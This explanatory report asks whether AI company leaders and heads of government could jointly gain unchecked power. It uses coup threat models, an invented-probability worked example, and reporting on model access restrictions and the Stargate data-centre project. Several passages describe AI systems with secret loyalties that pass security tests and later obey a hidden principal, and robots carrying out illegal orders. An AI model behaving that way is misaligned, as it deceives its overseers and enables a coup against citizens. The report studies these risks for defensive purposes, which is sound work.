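# AI Company Leaders as Partners of Heads of Government

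## What would it mean for an AI company leader to gain power through a head of government?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, train the most capable general AI models. A small literature is about whether a few people could use such models to gain power that courts, legislatures, voters and rivals can no longer check, which is what "power concentration" means in this report. Writers on the subject usually examine each kind of person who might do this separately, including the leader of an AI company and the head of government, meaning the president or prime minister who directs the executive branch of a state. They pay less attention to the possibility that the two might gain power together.

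Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* for Forethought, a research institute, which published it in April 2025. They give a typical list of the groups they consider most likely to use AI to stage a coup: leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials. (In the United States, the president is both head of state and head of government.) They think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

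AI company leaders and heads of government can be compared by their means, motive and opportunity to gain power. Filan (2025), in *46*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, suggested to Davidson that an AI company might be rather well placed, and Davidson partly agreed. He said that a company has its own best models by default, whereas a president would have to intervene heavily in the development process to get the same control over them. The company leader therefore has greater means, but the president has greater opportunity, because a president can act openly and claim a legitimate reason for every step. A company leader has to hide what the AI systems are really for, and a test invented five years later could expose an old model still in storage.

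Motive is harder to judge. Davidson and his co-authors make no claim about how many people in these positions would try to seize power, but they say someone might do so for personal aggrandisement, for an ideology, or in the belief that holding back would lead to catastrophe. They think the most plausible power seeker starts out wanting something much more moderate than control of a country.

These writers' scenarios also tend to treat company leaders and governments as separate threats. Davidson and colleagues sketch five fictional takeovers, each of which leaves one person or faction in power. Where a project leader and the government both appear, they are enemies. In one scenario, the government tries to break up a dominant AI company and the company's chief executive responds with an army of tiny drones. In another, the scientist in charge of a national AI project has robots surround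 the White House. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, takes a similar view when it discusses remedies, saying that more government oversight of AI companies could make a company power grab harder but a power grab by officials easier. This model, in which reducing one risk raises the other, is reasonable if company leaders and officials are rivals, but it works less well if each has what the other lacks and they decide to trade.

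### Three kinds of coup

A military coup is a seizure of power by people within the armed forces, usually senior officers. It can take very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite a 1967 coup in which 60 troops overthrew Dahomey's president and a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by ten soldiers. In his conversation with Filan, Davidson explained the small numbers with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's thesis that nobody in an army wants to fight the rest of it, so everyone tries to end up on the winning side. The plotters' main task is therefore to make the coup look as if it has already succeeded. They capture the radio station and announce that the generals are with them, and people believe it when nobody contradicts them.

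In a self-coup, a sitting leader removes the legal checks on his or her own power. Davidson uses "executive coup" to mean the same thing. The process tends to be slow. The leader puts loyalists into the courts and the legislature and changes laws to move authority into the executive branch. Eventually the old legal order is gone, though nobody can say exactly when it ended. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

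In a company-led coup, the leader of an AI company uses the company's systems to take control of the state from outside it. One route uses drones. Another uses the state's own forces, if the company has built hidden loyalties into the AI that the military buys. Davidson sees a serious technical obstacle to the second route. An automated military would consist of hundreds of specialised systems that interact in complicated ways, and contractors and security staff would review the designs. He does not know whether one company could keep secret control of all of it.

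These definitions classify coups by the plotters' starting position. A company leader who helps a president remove the checks on the presidency would be taking part in a self-coup, even though the leader holds no office and commands no troops.

### Loyal machines and unequal access

Rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers to fire and clerks to process paperwork, and those people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this dependence. They identify three risk factors, all of which assume AI far more capable than any that existed when they wrote.

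An AI system has singular loyalty if it openly puts the orders of one person or small group first. Suppose an army replaces infantry with robots trained to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief, and nobody has settled which comes first when the two conflict. In some situations the robots will then carry out illegal orders, including orders that help a coup. The army could adopt this design openly if somebody with authority pushed for it and the others gave way, either because of a crisis or because it can sound reasonable for a commander-in-chief to want the army's equipment to obey.

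A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its users or its institution but covertly serves someone else. A military drone might pass every security test and then, on the day of a coup, take orders from the chief executive of the company whose AI designed it. Davidson told Filan that 10 per cent of the systems could be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing when the constitutional position became confused. A secretly loyal system would work for its hidden principal flexibly, even in situations the principal never foresaw, whereas a simple backdoor makes a model misbehave only on a few rare inputs. Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that it would be very difficult to build secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, but much easier once AI systems did most of the work of developing new AI.

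Exclusive access means that a few people control AI capabilities much stronger than anyone else's. Suppose a company builds a model that is extraordinarily good at hacking. It withholds the model from the public for safety reasons and then from most of its own staff for security reasons, but the chief executive and a handful of aides still use it. Each restriction is sensible, but together they give these few people a capability that no regulator, rival or newspaper can match or even observe. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* calls this asymmetric software access and lists it as one mechanism by which AI could disproportionately empower a few actors. Davidson and colleagues expect the demand for such access to come from either a company leader, who could cite productivity or legal liability, or a head of state, who could cite national security.

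The risk factors can reinforce one another. A company leader whose internal AI workforce is openly loyal to him could order it to put secret loyalties into the next generation of models, with no human engineer in a position to object. A head of state with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army.

### Coalitions and their lookalikes

An executive-state coalition is a continuing exchange in which a company leader (the "executive") and a head of government each supply what the other needs to hold or extend power. For example, a president might shield an AI company from regulators and steer land and electricity to its data centres. In return, the company's leader gives the president's staff models that the opposition cannot get. Both expect the exchange to continue, and both would be weaker if it stopped. They don't need a written agreement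 or a shared plan to take over anything, but the exchange must help each of them hold or extend power, so an ordinary sale of software to the government doesn't count.

Lobbying is the ordinary activity that most resembles gaining power through a head of government. A company leader who visits the president to argue against a safety rule may well succeed, but the president can refuse and be no weaker afterwards. Competitors, unions and campaigners can lobby the president too. The sign of a coalition is that the head of government has come to depend on what the company leader supplies. Campaign money can create such dependence, so the line between heavy lobbying and a coalition isn't sharp.

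An ordinary government contract also involves an exchange, often a long one, but the customer is the state rather than the president personally. The contract survives an election, courts can hear disputes about it, the legislature can cut its funding, and other suppliers can bid for the work. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy military AI from several providers and developers to prohibit assisting coups in their terms of service. Those features keep a contract ordinary. If the models serve the president's own political ends, or if the arrangement would end the day a different president took office, the contract has probably become part of a larger personal deal between the president and the company's leader.

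In regulatory capture, the agency that should supervise an industry comes to serve it. The industry gains, but the head of government may gain nothing or even lose. An observer can therefore tell capture from partnership by asking what the head of government gets. 80,000 Hours describes a hypothetical case in which the US government places all American AI development under a council of officials and company executives. One company, Apex, holds three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's models forecast that this would cause economic collapse, and the proposal fails. The council is formally a partnership between state and company, but this is capture because the president has lost to Apex without fully realizing it.

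In state coercion, officials threaten a company with lost contracts, investigations or worse, and its leader complies. The head of government can gain a great deal of power from this, perhaps enough to count as power concentration, but the company leader gains only relief from the threat and would stop cooperating if it went away. Real cases can mix coercion with partnership, since a leader who receives favours may also expect punishment if he stops cooperating. It therefore helps to know whether he could leave and lose only the favours.

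Nationalisation ends the exchange, because the state now owns or controls what the company leader used to trade. If the head of government can dismiss the person directing the models at will, that person is a subordinate, whatever their job title. Davidson and colleagues point out that senior officials effectively become the executives of the AI project if the state controls AI development tightly enough. But a formal takeover doesn't always ensure that the head of government can dismiss the person in charge. The scientist in their White House scenario is a government appointee with very broad authority, and by the time the president would want to dismiss him, the machines follow only his instructions.

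Even without knowing anyone's motives, outsiders can at least partly observe who can end the arrangement, who would be weaker without it, and whether courts, legislatures and competing suppliers still have a say. Secrecy makes this harder, since a classified contract may hide the terms that would show which kind of arrangement it is.

### Influence, office and power without checks

A coalition does not necessarily concentrate power in the sense used here. Whether it does depends on what the partners gain, and discussions of AI and power often conflate three different results.

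A company leader may gain influence over policy, as when the president adopts his view on chip exports or drops a rule he disliked. Other people can fight the decision, and the next government can reverse it. He may also gain lawful office, as the head of an agency or as an adviser with a formal mandate. The office brings authority, but the law limits it, judges can review what the holder does, and the president can end the appointment. Both results can be bad for the public, but they can also be ordinary politics. Business people have long advised governments and served in them.

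In this report, power concentration means only power that escapes checks, which differs in kind from power that remains subject to them. Suppose a court orders a government to stop using AI to monitor the opposition, but the monitoring continues. AI systems that obey the president have replaced the officials who would have carried out the order, and the only engineers who can switch those systems off answer to the president's partner at the company. The court still exists, but its ruling has no effect. Nobody has shown that any of the recent dealings between American AI company leaders and the White House was a joint attempt to gain this kind of power.

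80,000 Hours sets a higher bar, reserving "extreme power concentration" for a world in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. By that standard, even a successful coup in the United States might be only a step toward extreme concentration, since no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all of those decisions. The lower bar suits a question about alliances within one country, because losing working courts and elections there would matter a great deal even if other countries kept theirs.

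Influence and office can also be early stages of something worse. A self-coup proceeds by steps, many of them legal, and if Davidson and his co-authors are right that power seekers usually start with moderate aims, the first steps of a dangerous coalition may look identical to everything a harmless one does. An observer can learn very little from one appointment or one favourable order, and more from what happens when somebody uses a check: whether the government obeys a judge who rules against it, whether a committee that asks for documents gets them, and whether a rival company that wins a contract is allowed to keep it.

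## What can an AI company and a head of government do together that neither can do alone?

A person who wants to take over a state with AI needs the best AI, its loyalty, and the state to deploy it. As Davidson told Filan in August 2025, a company leader already has the AI but has to hide its loyalty, while a president can demand loyalty openly but has to get the AI. Davidson was comparing people acting separately, and he saw arguments on both sides about who was more likely to succeed. If the two worked together, the company leader could supply the AI and the president could openly demand its loyalty.

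The company leader's problem is largely uncertainty. Davidson thought that a company considering giving its model a secret loyalty couldn't know what outside users would try on the model, whether its own employees would test for hidden goals, or whether it could destroy every record of the training data. The company might not learn whether the plan was feasible until late in the development of superintelligent AI.

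A president has no such worry, and can argue in public that drones have never checked whether an order was legal. Davidson thought obedient military AI could be enough for a coup by itself, and the plan is obvious enough that nobody needs a brilliant AI strategist to think of it. Filan suggested American law might even allow it. Davidson replied that the Constitution is clearly designed to limit presidential control of the military, but he couldn't be confident that the text rules out a loyal robot army, since nobody wrote it with one in mind.

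He was much less sure that a president could succeed with exclusive access alone. An AI adviser might explain how to get loyal systems into the army, but the state would still have to deploy them.

Filan also asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said 10 per cent, which he called "very made up" and which was roughly his estimate for a takeover by AI itself. He thought it fairly likely that a very small number of companies will build superintelligent systems and that their leaders will want somewhat more power than they have. His example was Elon Musk, who he said had altered the instructions given to xAI's chatbot Grok so that it promoted political views Musk likes. He doubted that a company leader would ever do something as egregious as installing a secret loyalty, and that the scheme would work technically. Putting each of these at 40 per cent gives 16 per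 cent, which he treated as roughly consistent with 10. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a company leader or the president could carry out a coup and one might add the two probabilities.

Both doubtful steps are in the company's route, and a president's cooperation would make them easier. A company leader who would never build a secret loyalty might agree to supply openly loyal systems to an elected president who says the law requires them. The technical step would be easier too, because the company would no longer have to hide the loyalty from military reviewers if their commander-in-chief had ordered it. Adding the company's route to the president's leaves out this joint case, which would need a separate term in the sum.

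### What each partner would bring

The table lists the main assets each partner would bring in a country like the United States. The ratings are rough judgements of how hard it would be for the other partner to get that asset without help.

| Asset | Who has it | How hard it is for the other to obtain alone |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Company leader | Easy to moderate if the government only wants to use them. Hard if it wants to change whom they obey, which takes the underlying model files and people who understand them. |
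| Computing power | Company leader, often through cloud suppliers | Hard at short notice. A government can pay for data centres, but they take years to build. |
| Engineers | Company leader | Hard. Officials can seize a building, but skilled staff can resign or work badly. |
| Legal authority | Head of government | Nearly impossible without office. An appointment brings some, and the head of government can take it back. |
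| Command of forces | Head of government | Nearly impossible openly. A covert attempt would depend on secret loyalties that may not work. |
| Procurement | Head of government, within limits set by legislature and courts | Hard. A company can bid and lobby but cannot award itself a contract or exclude a competitor. |
| Secrecy rules | Head of government | Hard. A company has trade secrets and confidentiality agreements but cannot classify a project. |
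| Energy and land permits | Head of government, along with regional and local authorities | Moderate. A company can apply like anyone else or buy existing power, usually more slowly. |
| Protection from prosecution or regulation | Head of government, in part | Hard. A company can hire lawyers but cannot drop a case. A US president can pardon only federal crimes. |

Several of these assets are of little use until someone combines them. Davidson and colleagues note that governments often hold legal powers they don't fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use those powers fully, for instance by enforcing tax or licensing rules mainly against opponents. An AI company has no authority to open investigations itself, but it could supply AI workers to a president who has that authority and a limited number of investigators.

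Davidson told Filan that a company-led coup would become doubtful if another company's AI controlled half the military. The company has little control over that, but the government could prevent it by buying all its military AI from one supplier.

In April 2026 the US government was worried about running short of a private company's computing power. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. About 50 organisations had access, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, the White House objected partly because of possible misuse and partly because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve everyone without degrading the government's own use of the model. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits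 as it blocks wider access* adds that officials, including adviser David Sacks, believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. New capacity was on order but would take time to arrive.

Secrecy is one of the few assets that both partners already have, and they can combine it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that the most advanced AI systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, where outsiders know very little about how staff use them. A government could also classify this information, so that an employee who disclosed it would risk prison as well as their job. The paper suggests a much more benign exchange, in which companies tell the government about their internal systems and receive energy and better security in return. That information would help agencies supervise the company, but a head of government in a coalition with the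 company would have reason to keep it from them.

The state could also prolong a company's lead. Davidson and colleagues think a leading company might lobby for restrictions on its competitors, and that a government which centralised AI development could give the resulting project a lead of many years. They add that a government that can fund itself by taxing AI companies has less economic reason to keep its citizens prosperous, much as oil revenue makes some governments less accountable. The company and the government would then each have a financial interest in the other's survival.

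### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a plotter has to clear three hurdles. The first is access, which means obtaining the best AI in a form the plotter can change. The second is loyalty, which means making that AI obey the plotter without being stopped. The third is deployment, which means having the state use the loyal systems where they matter. All the numbers below are invented, and each is the probability of success if someone tries.

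| Plotter | Access | Loyalty not blocked | Deployment | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leader alone | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.027 |
| Head of government alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Both together | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |

The last column is the product of the other three. At each hurdle the pair relies on whichever partner is better placed, so their joint chance uses the company leader's 0.9 for access and the head of government's figures for the rest. The two solo chances add up to 0.107, and the joint chance is more than three times that. The gap arises because the chances are multiplied, so the company leader's access does him little good alone when his chance of getting away with a hidden loyalty is one in ten.

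Joining forces multiplies the company leader's chance by about 13 and the head of government's by 4.5. The head of government's chance rises only because access to the best AI rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The company leader's value to the head of government therefore depends entirely on how hard it is to get the best AI without such an ally.

Both people must also be willing, which may be rare. But if joint attempts succeed 36 per cent of the time and solo attempts by heads of government succeed 8 per cent of the time, joint attempts would need to be only about 22 per cent as common to lead to as many successes.

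Multiplying the chances is right only if passing one hurdle doesn't affect the chance of passing the next, and Davidson and colleagues give reasons to doubt that. Access to a good AI adviser helps with the other two hurdles, and a war could weaken scrutiny of everything at once. In the extreme case, anyone who passes their hardest hurdle also passes the other two. Their chance of passing all three is then their chance of passing the hardest one, which is 0.1 for the company leader, 0.2 for the head of government and 0.5 for the pair. The pair's chance is still higher than the sum of the solo chances, which is now 0.3, but by less than a factor of two.

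Clearing one hurdle could also make another harder. A president who publicly takes over a company's models may alarm the courts and the legislature, which then keep the president from securing loyalty. If the hurdles conflict as much as the figures in the table allow, the joint chance of success falls to 0.2 and both solo chances fall to zero. So the alliance could do worse than the two solo attempts combined if the cooperation itself causes alarm while the solo plotters somehow go unnoticed.

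A second conspirator also adds aides, messages and grudges that could expose the plot. Suppose exposure ends a fifth of solo attempts and the partners' risks are independent. Exposure then ends 36 per cent of joint attempts. The chances of success become 0.022 for the company leader, 0.064 for the head of government and 0.23 for the pair, so the alliance keeps most of its advantage. Even if exposure ended no solo attempts, it would have to end about 70 per cent of joint ones to reduce the pair's chance to 0.107, the original sum of the two solo chances.

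A plot that many engineers have to keep secret could be exposed. Davidson told Filan that if a company told its staff about a coup and asked them not to mention it, this would backfire. But exposure threatens only what the plotters are hiding. If the president has already announced that government AI will follow presidential directives, a leaked design document reveals nothing new. The secret part may be an intention that neither partner has written down.

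### Could a head of government get the best AI without an ally?

The case for an alliance weakens quickly if the head of government can buy or compel access. If the head of government's access figure rises from 0.2 to 0.6, their chance of succeeding alone becomes 0.24. At 0.9 it becomes 0.36, and the company leader adds nothing.

Mythos Preview, one of the world's strongest hacking models, is a test of how much a government can get without a friendly company. In mid-April 2026, Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing the model's use in federal agencies while the government was trying to blacklist Anthropic, its developer, as a supply-chain risk. Three days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence, was already using the model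 despite the dispute. The agency's British counterparts said they had access through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

It did not have exclusive access to the model, however. Axios put the number of organisations with access at around 40 at that point. Access also spread slowly within the government. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in mid-June that the US cyberdefence agency had received full access only about a week earlier and still had no clear guidance from the White House. The government's contracts with Anthropic had also broken down over terms of use. The Next Web recounts that chief executive Dario Amodei had said publicly that he would not permit the military to use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A model bought on such terms is useful to a president,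 but a self-coup requires AI that will carry out orders its maker forbids.

A president might be able to pressure a company into dropping those terms. Davidson told Filan that no explicit checks stopped the executive branch from demanding models without guardrails, and that a few competing companies could be in a weak position to refuse. The invented 0.2 is therefore much too low for a head of government who only wants to use the best AI. It may still be reasonable for one who wants to decide whom the AI obeys, because that takes engineers willing to do the work.

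By June the administration was deciding who else could have the newest models. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI had restricted its GPT-5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers approved by the administration. Anthropic had taken two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. An executive order that month had set up an officially voluntary process for vetting advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that political appointees were choosing who got access company by company, with no law or oversight behind them. OpenAI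 said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

The administration had just delayed models from two leading rivals. Nobody has shown that these restrictions were part of a joint bid for power, but they are relevant to what a coalition could do. A company can withhold its own model from the public, but it cannot keep a competitor's model off the market.

### How long did exclusive access last?

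Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that anyone can download came close to matching it on one test of cyberattack ability. Anthropic announced the limited release in early April, and a small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum got into the model the same day, according to The Next Web. In August, the Chinese company Zhipu AI released the downloadable model, GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned known software flaws into working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

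Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, ran the comparison for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu's. They say the limited release was always meant to give trusted defenders a head start before such abilities spread, and that models with those abilities have now arrived. One close result doesn't show that the two models are equal at every kind of hacking. But five months is a short time for a plot that depends on nobody else having such AI. An American president can delay the release of an American model but can't recall a Chinese one that people have already downloaded.

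OpenAI meanwhile kept restricting its newest systems. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that when the company prepared a broad release of GPT-6 Astra in September, it reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a limited group of testers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes two levels of access for approved defenders, one for general models with adapted safeguards and a higher one, Daybreak Red, for models trained specially for security work. On 5 November the company announced GPT-6 Cyber. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that only a limited number of Daybreak Red customers would get it at first, and that OpenAI claimed it outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6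 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*, all approved Daybreak Red customers were to get it in the following weeks, and OpenAI gave them all the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, on launch day.

Exclusive access in 2026 was therefore real but temporary, and dozens of organisations had it, not just a handful of people. But customer lists don't show who has access inside the companies. Davidson and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies already used models internally for months before releasing them and had no duty to disclose what those models could do. They also expect a lead of a few months to matter far more once AI speeds up its own development.

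### Replaceable partners and unfinished machines

Competition between AI companies limits what any one company leader can ask for, because if Anthropic refuses, a president can try OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI. It also raises the head of government's chance of finding a partner. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each of five company leaders has a 20% chance of agreeing and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one agrees is then 67%.

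Rival AI companies provide protection if the same institutions use their systems. Davidson suggested to Filan that two companies' AIs could check each other for secret loyalties, or that one could control a military robot while the other could shut it down. This works well against a company leader acting alone, but if the leader is working with the head of government, it works only if someone else, in practice probably the legislature, can insist on a second supplier.

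The argument also assumes more capable AI than exists today. Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that loyal systems are dangerous only once governments and armies rely on them. Models have become much better since then, especially at hacking, but they still can't replace an army or most of a civil service. If that makes the deployment figure 0.01 for everybody, the solo chances in the example fall to about 0.001 each and the joint chance to 0.0045. An alliance would still help, but the plotters would almost certainly fail because they would need soldiers and officials, who can refuse.

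A slow self-coup requires less from AI. Davidson and colleagues think AI could help a leader win elections, find legal loopholes and spread propaganda without any military AI. The leader's advantage in such work comes from having much better AI than the opposition, and the restrictions of 2026 gave a president little of that advantage. They mostly concerned hacking, and Fried reported that OpenAI was preparing to release the rest of Astra broadly, so the president's opponents could expect much the same help with strategy and legal research.

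## What did each side gain from the Stargate announcement?

Stargate is a plan to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. He appeared with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank; and Larry Ellison, the chairman of the software and cloud company Oracle. Almost two years have passed, long enough to check how much help with land, energy and permits the companies received and what Trump got in return.

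### The announcement

*Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement OpenAI and SoftBank published the same day, describes a new company that intends to invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. SoftBank took charge of finances and OpenAI of operations, with Son as chairman. Microsoft and the chip designers Nvidia and Arm joined as technology partners.

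The statement mentions no public money, and Trump offered none. Instead, he said he would use emergency declarations to help get the project built, and that the companies could generate electricity at their own sites if they wanted to, according to the official transcript in The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025).

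The businessmen praised Trump in return. Altman said they couldn't do Stargate without him, and Son said they wouldn't have decided to do it if Trump had lost. Son also recalled promising Trump a $100 billion investment in December. Trump had told him to make it $200 billion, he said, and now he was back with $500 billion. Trump then told reporters that Stargate was in addition to Son's earlier pledge, although Son had just made it sound like a larger version of the same promise.

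### What was already under way

Ellison told Trump that the project would be "simply impossible" without him. A few sentences later he said that the first data centres, ten buildings of half a million square feet each, were already under construction in Abilene, Texas, so the companies had plainly started before Trump had any power to help them.

The idea for Stargate predated Trump's election. RTÉ noted that the technology news site The Information had reported in March 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft were planning a $100 billion data centre project for 2028, including a supercomputer called Stargate. Three days after the White House event, The Washington Post reported that the partners had worked on the new deal for months before Trump won.

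Federal help with land wasn't new either. In his last week in office, President Joe Biden had signed an order that opened federal land to data centres and energy production. When a reporter asked Trump whether he would rescind it, he said no, because it sounded like something he would like.

S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) suggests that OpenAI picked the date to benefit from the political publicity around the new administration. This explains the timing better than the speeches do. A businessman risks nothing by telling a president to his face that he made a project possible, so the praise is weak evidence of what would have happened without him. Son's version may still be partly true, because SoftBank might have promised less under a president it expected to be less friendly, but nobody can check that.

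Altman also gained from a new agreement that week, in which Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing power elsewhere if Microsoft declined to supply it. Microsoft had been OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Stargate would hardly have been possible without its permission, which Trump could not have given.

### Did the partners have the money?

Elon Musk, who controls the rival company xAI and had just taken a government role under Trump, said publicly that Stargate lacked the money it had promised. Altman denied it. Rene Haas, the chief executive of Arm, called the financial backing "quite solid".

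Musk's doubts about the funding had some basis in January 2025. The Information reported that SoftBank and OpenAI had each committed $19 billion and that Oracle and MGX would each put in $7 billion. The total of $52 billion was about half of what the partners said they would start spending immediately, and they expected to get the rest from other investors and lenders. SoftBank planned to borrow its first $10 billion from the Japanese bank Mizuho and others. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that the venture had still not raised money towards the $500 billion. It gave American trade policy as one of the reasons, so Trump may have been slowing the construction he had promised to make easy.

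Construction in Abilene continued because other companies were paying for it. JPMorgan Chase agreed in May 2025 to lend $2.3 billion for the site, which a group of developers was building and leasing to Oracle. By March 2026 Oracle was reportedly carrying more than $100 billion of debt to meet its Stargate commitments and spending more cash than it took in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. In November 2026 it raised another $20 billion, half by selling shares and half by borrowing. CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise* reports that Oracle then declared its OpenAI contract fully funded. The contract is reportedly worth $300 billion over five years from 2027, according to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026).

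Musk was roughly right that the partners didn't have the money, but they later raised much of it, mostly by having Oracle and other suppliers borrow. None of this financing came from the US Treasury.

### What the partners had built by November 2026

OpenAI later described its January 2025 promise as $500 billion and 10 gigawatts of capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that in April 2026 the company said it had reached 10 gigawatts, years before its 2029 deadline. But that figure counts capacity under contract, including 2 gigawatts from Amazon, which wasn't one of Stargate's founders. The capacity OpenAI could use was much smaller. At the end of 2025, the servers running its services totaled 1.9 gigawatts across all suppliers, according to LeMagIT's *IA américaine : Stargate abandonne son premier datacenter*.

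Abilene is the most advanced site. In March 2026 two of its eight buildings were running, and Oracle expected the other six by the middle of the year, for a total of about 1.2 gigawatts. On 20 November, some months after that date, Oracle described the campus as nearly complete, though OpenAI had already trained its flagship model GPT-6 Astra there. The full 1.2 gigawatts would be about an eighth of Stargate's target, and 22 of the project's 48 months had passed by then.

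Oracle and OpenAI also considered expanding Abilene to about 2 gigawatts but dropped the idea in March 2026. Tom's Hardware cites failed financing talks, a winter storm that disrupted the cooling equipment, and a wait of about a year for power for the expansion. By then Nvidia would be selling better chips than the ones OpenAI had planned to install. OpenAI said it would put the capacity elsewhere. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* lists OpenAI's other American campuses in Shackelford and Milam counties in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and Wisconsin. Abroad, OpenAI paused a British project because of energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

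The table shows the sites with the most recent information, including those in Pike County and Abu Dhabi, the two that the US government has helped most.

| Site | Planned size | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Nearly complete in November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Gigawatt-scale, with a 2.6 GW gas plant | Construction well under way; permit for the gas plant in November 2026 |
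| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Chips equal to about 5.1 million Nvidia H100s by late 2028 (projection) | Under construction in September 2026 |
| Pike County, Ohio | 8 GW | OpenAI signed a lease in August 2026; first 800 MW due in 2028 |
| Abu Dhabi | 1 GW, on a campus planned for 5 GW | First 200 MW almost finished in October 2026 |

Trump had promised to make on-site generation like the Shackelford County gas plant easy, but the plant's permit came from the state of Texas. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, reports that the state approved it on 19 November, just after ending a two-month pause in such approvals. An earlier permit had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had campaigned on stopping all data centre permits until the state adopted new safeguards. If OpenAI had needed this permit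 a few months later, Trump's goodwill might not have been enough.

### Federal land and Japanese money in Ohio

The clearest federal help came in March 2026, 14 months after the Stargate announcement, when the government announced a partnership with SoftBank and its subsidiary SB Energy at a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright credited Trump with using federal land to help the country win the AI race. Under the deal, a company affiliated with SB Energy leases the land and builds a data centre campus on it. The department did not state the rent when it announced the lease. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet (2026), SB Energy will also pay $4.2 billion for transmission lines and cover the cost of a faster clean-up of the site.

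The campus needs a lot of electricity. Japan is providing $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, as part of the $550 billion of investment it promised in its trade deal with Trump. SB Energy plans to build the plant, but the Free Press Journal reports that the US government will own it. This is a form of public support, even if American taxpayers didn't provide the money, because the administration negotiated for the Japanese investment and could have used this part of it for something else.

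OpenAI became the tenant in August 2026. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the lease term as 20 years, while *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (Axios, 2026) gives it as ten. Construction should continue until 2032, more than three years after Trump's term ends. OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal*. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments, so it would bear much of the loss if OpenAI couldn't pay.

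Trump gets something he can show voters. In January 2025, he predicted that Stargate would create over 100,000 jobs almost immediately. OpenAI expects the Ohio campus to provide 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, though spread over many years.

### The extension to Abu Dhabi

During Trump's visit to the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati technology company G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In January 2026 the UAE's AI minister said the cluster would cost more than $30 billion, 50% more than the first estimate (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*).

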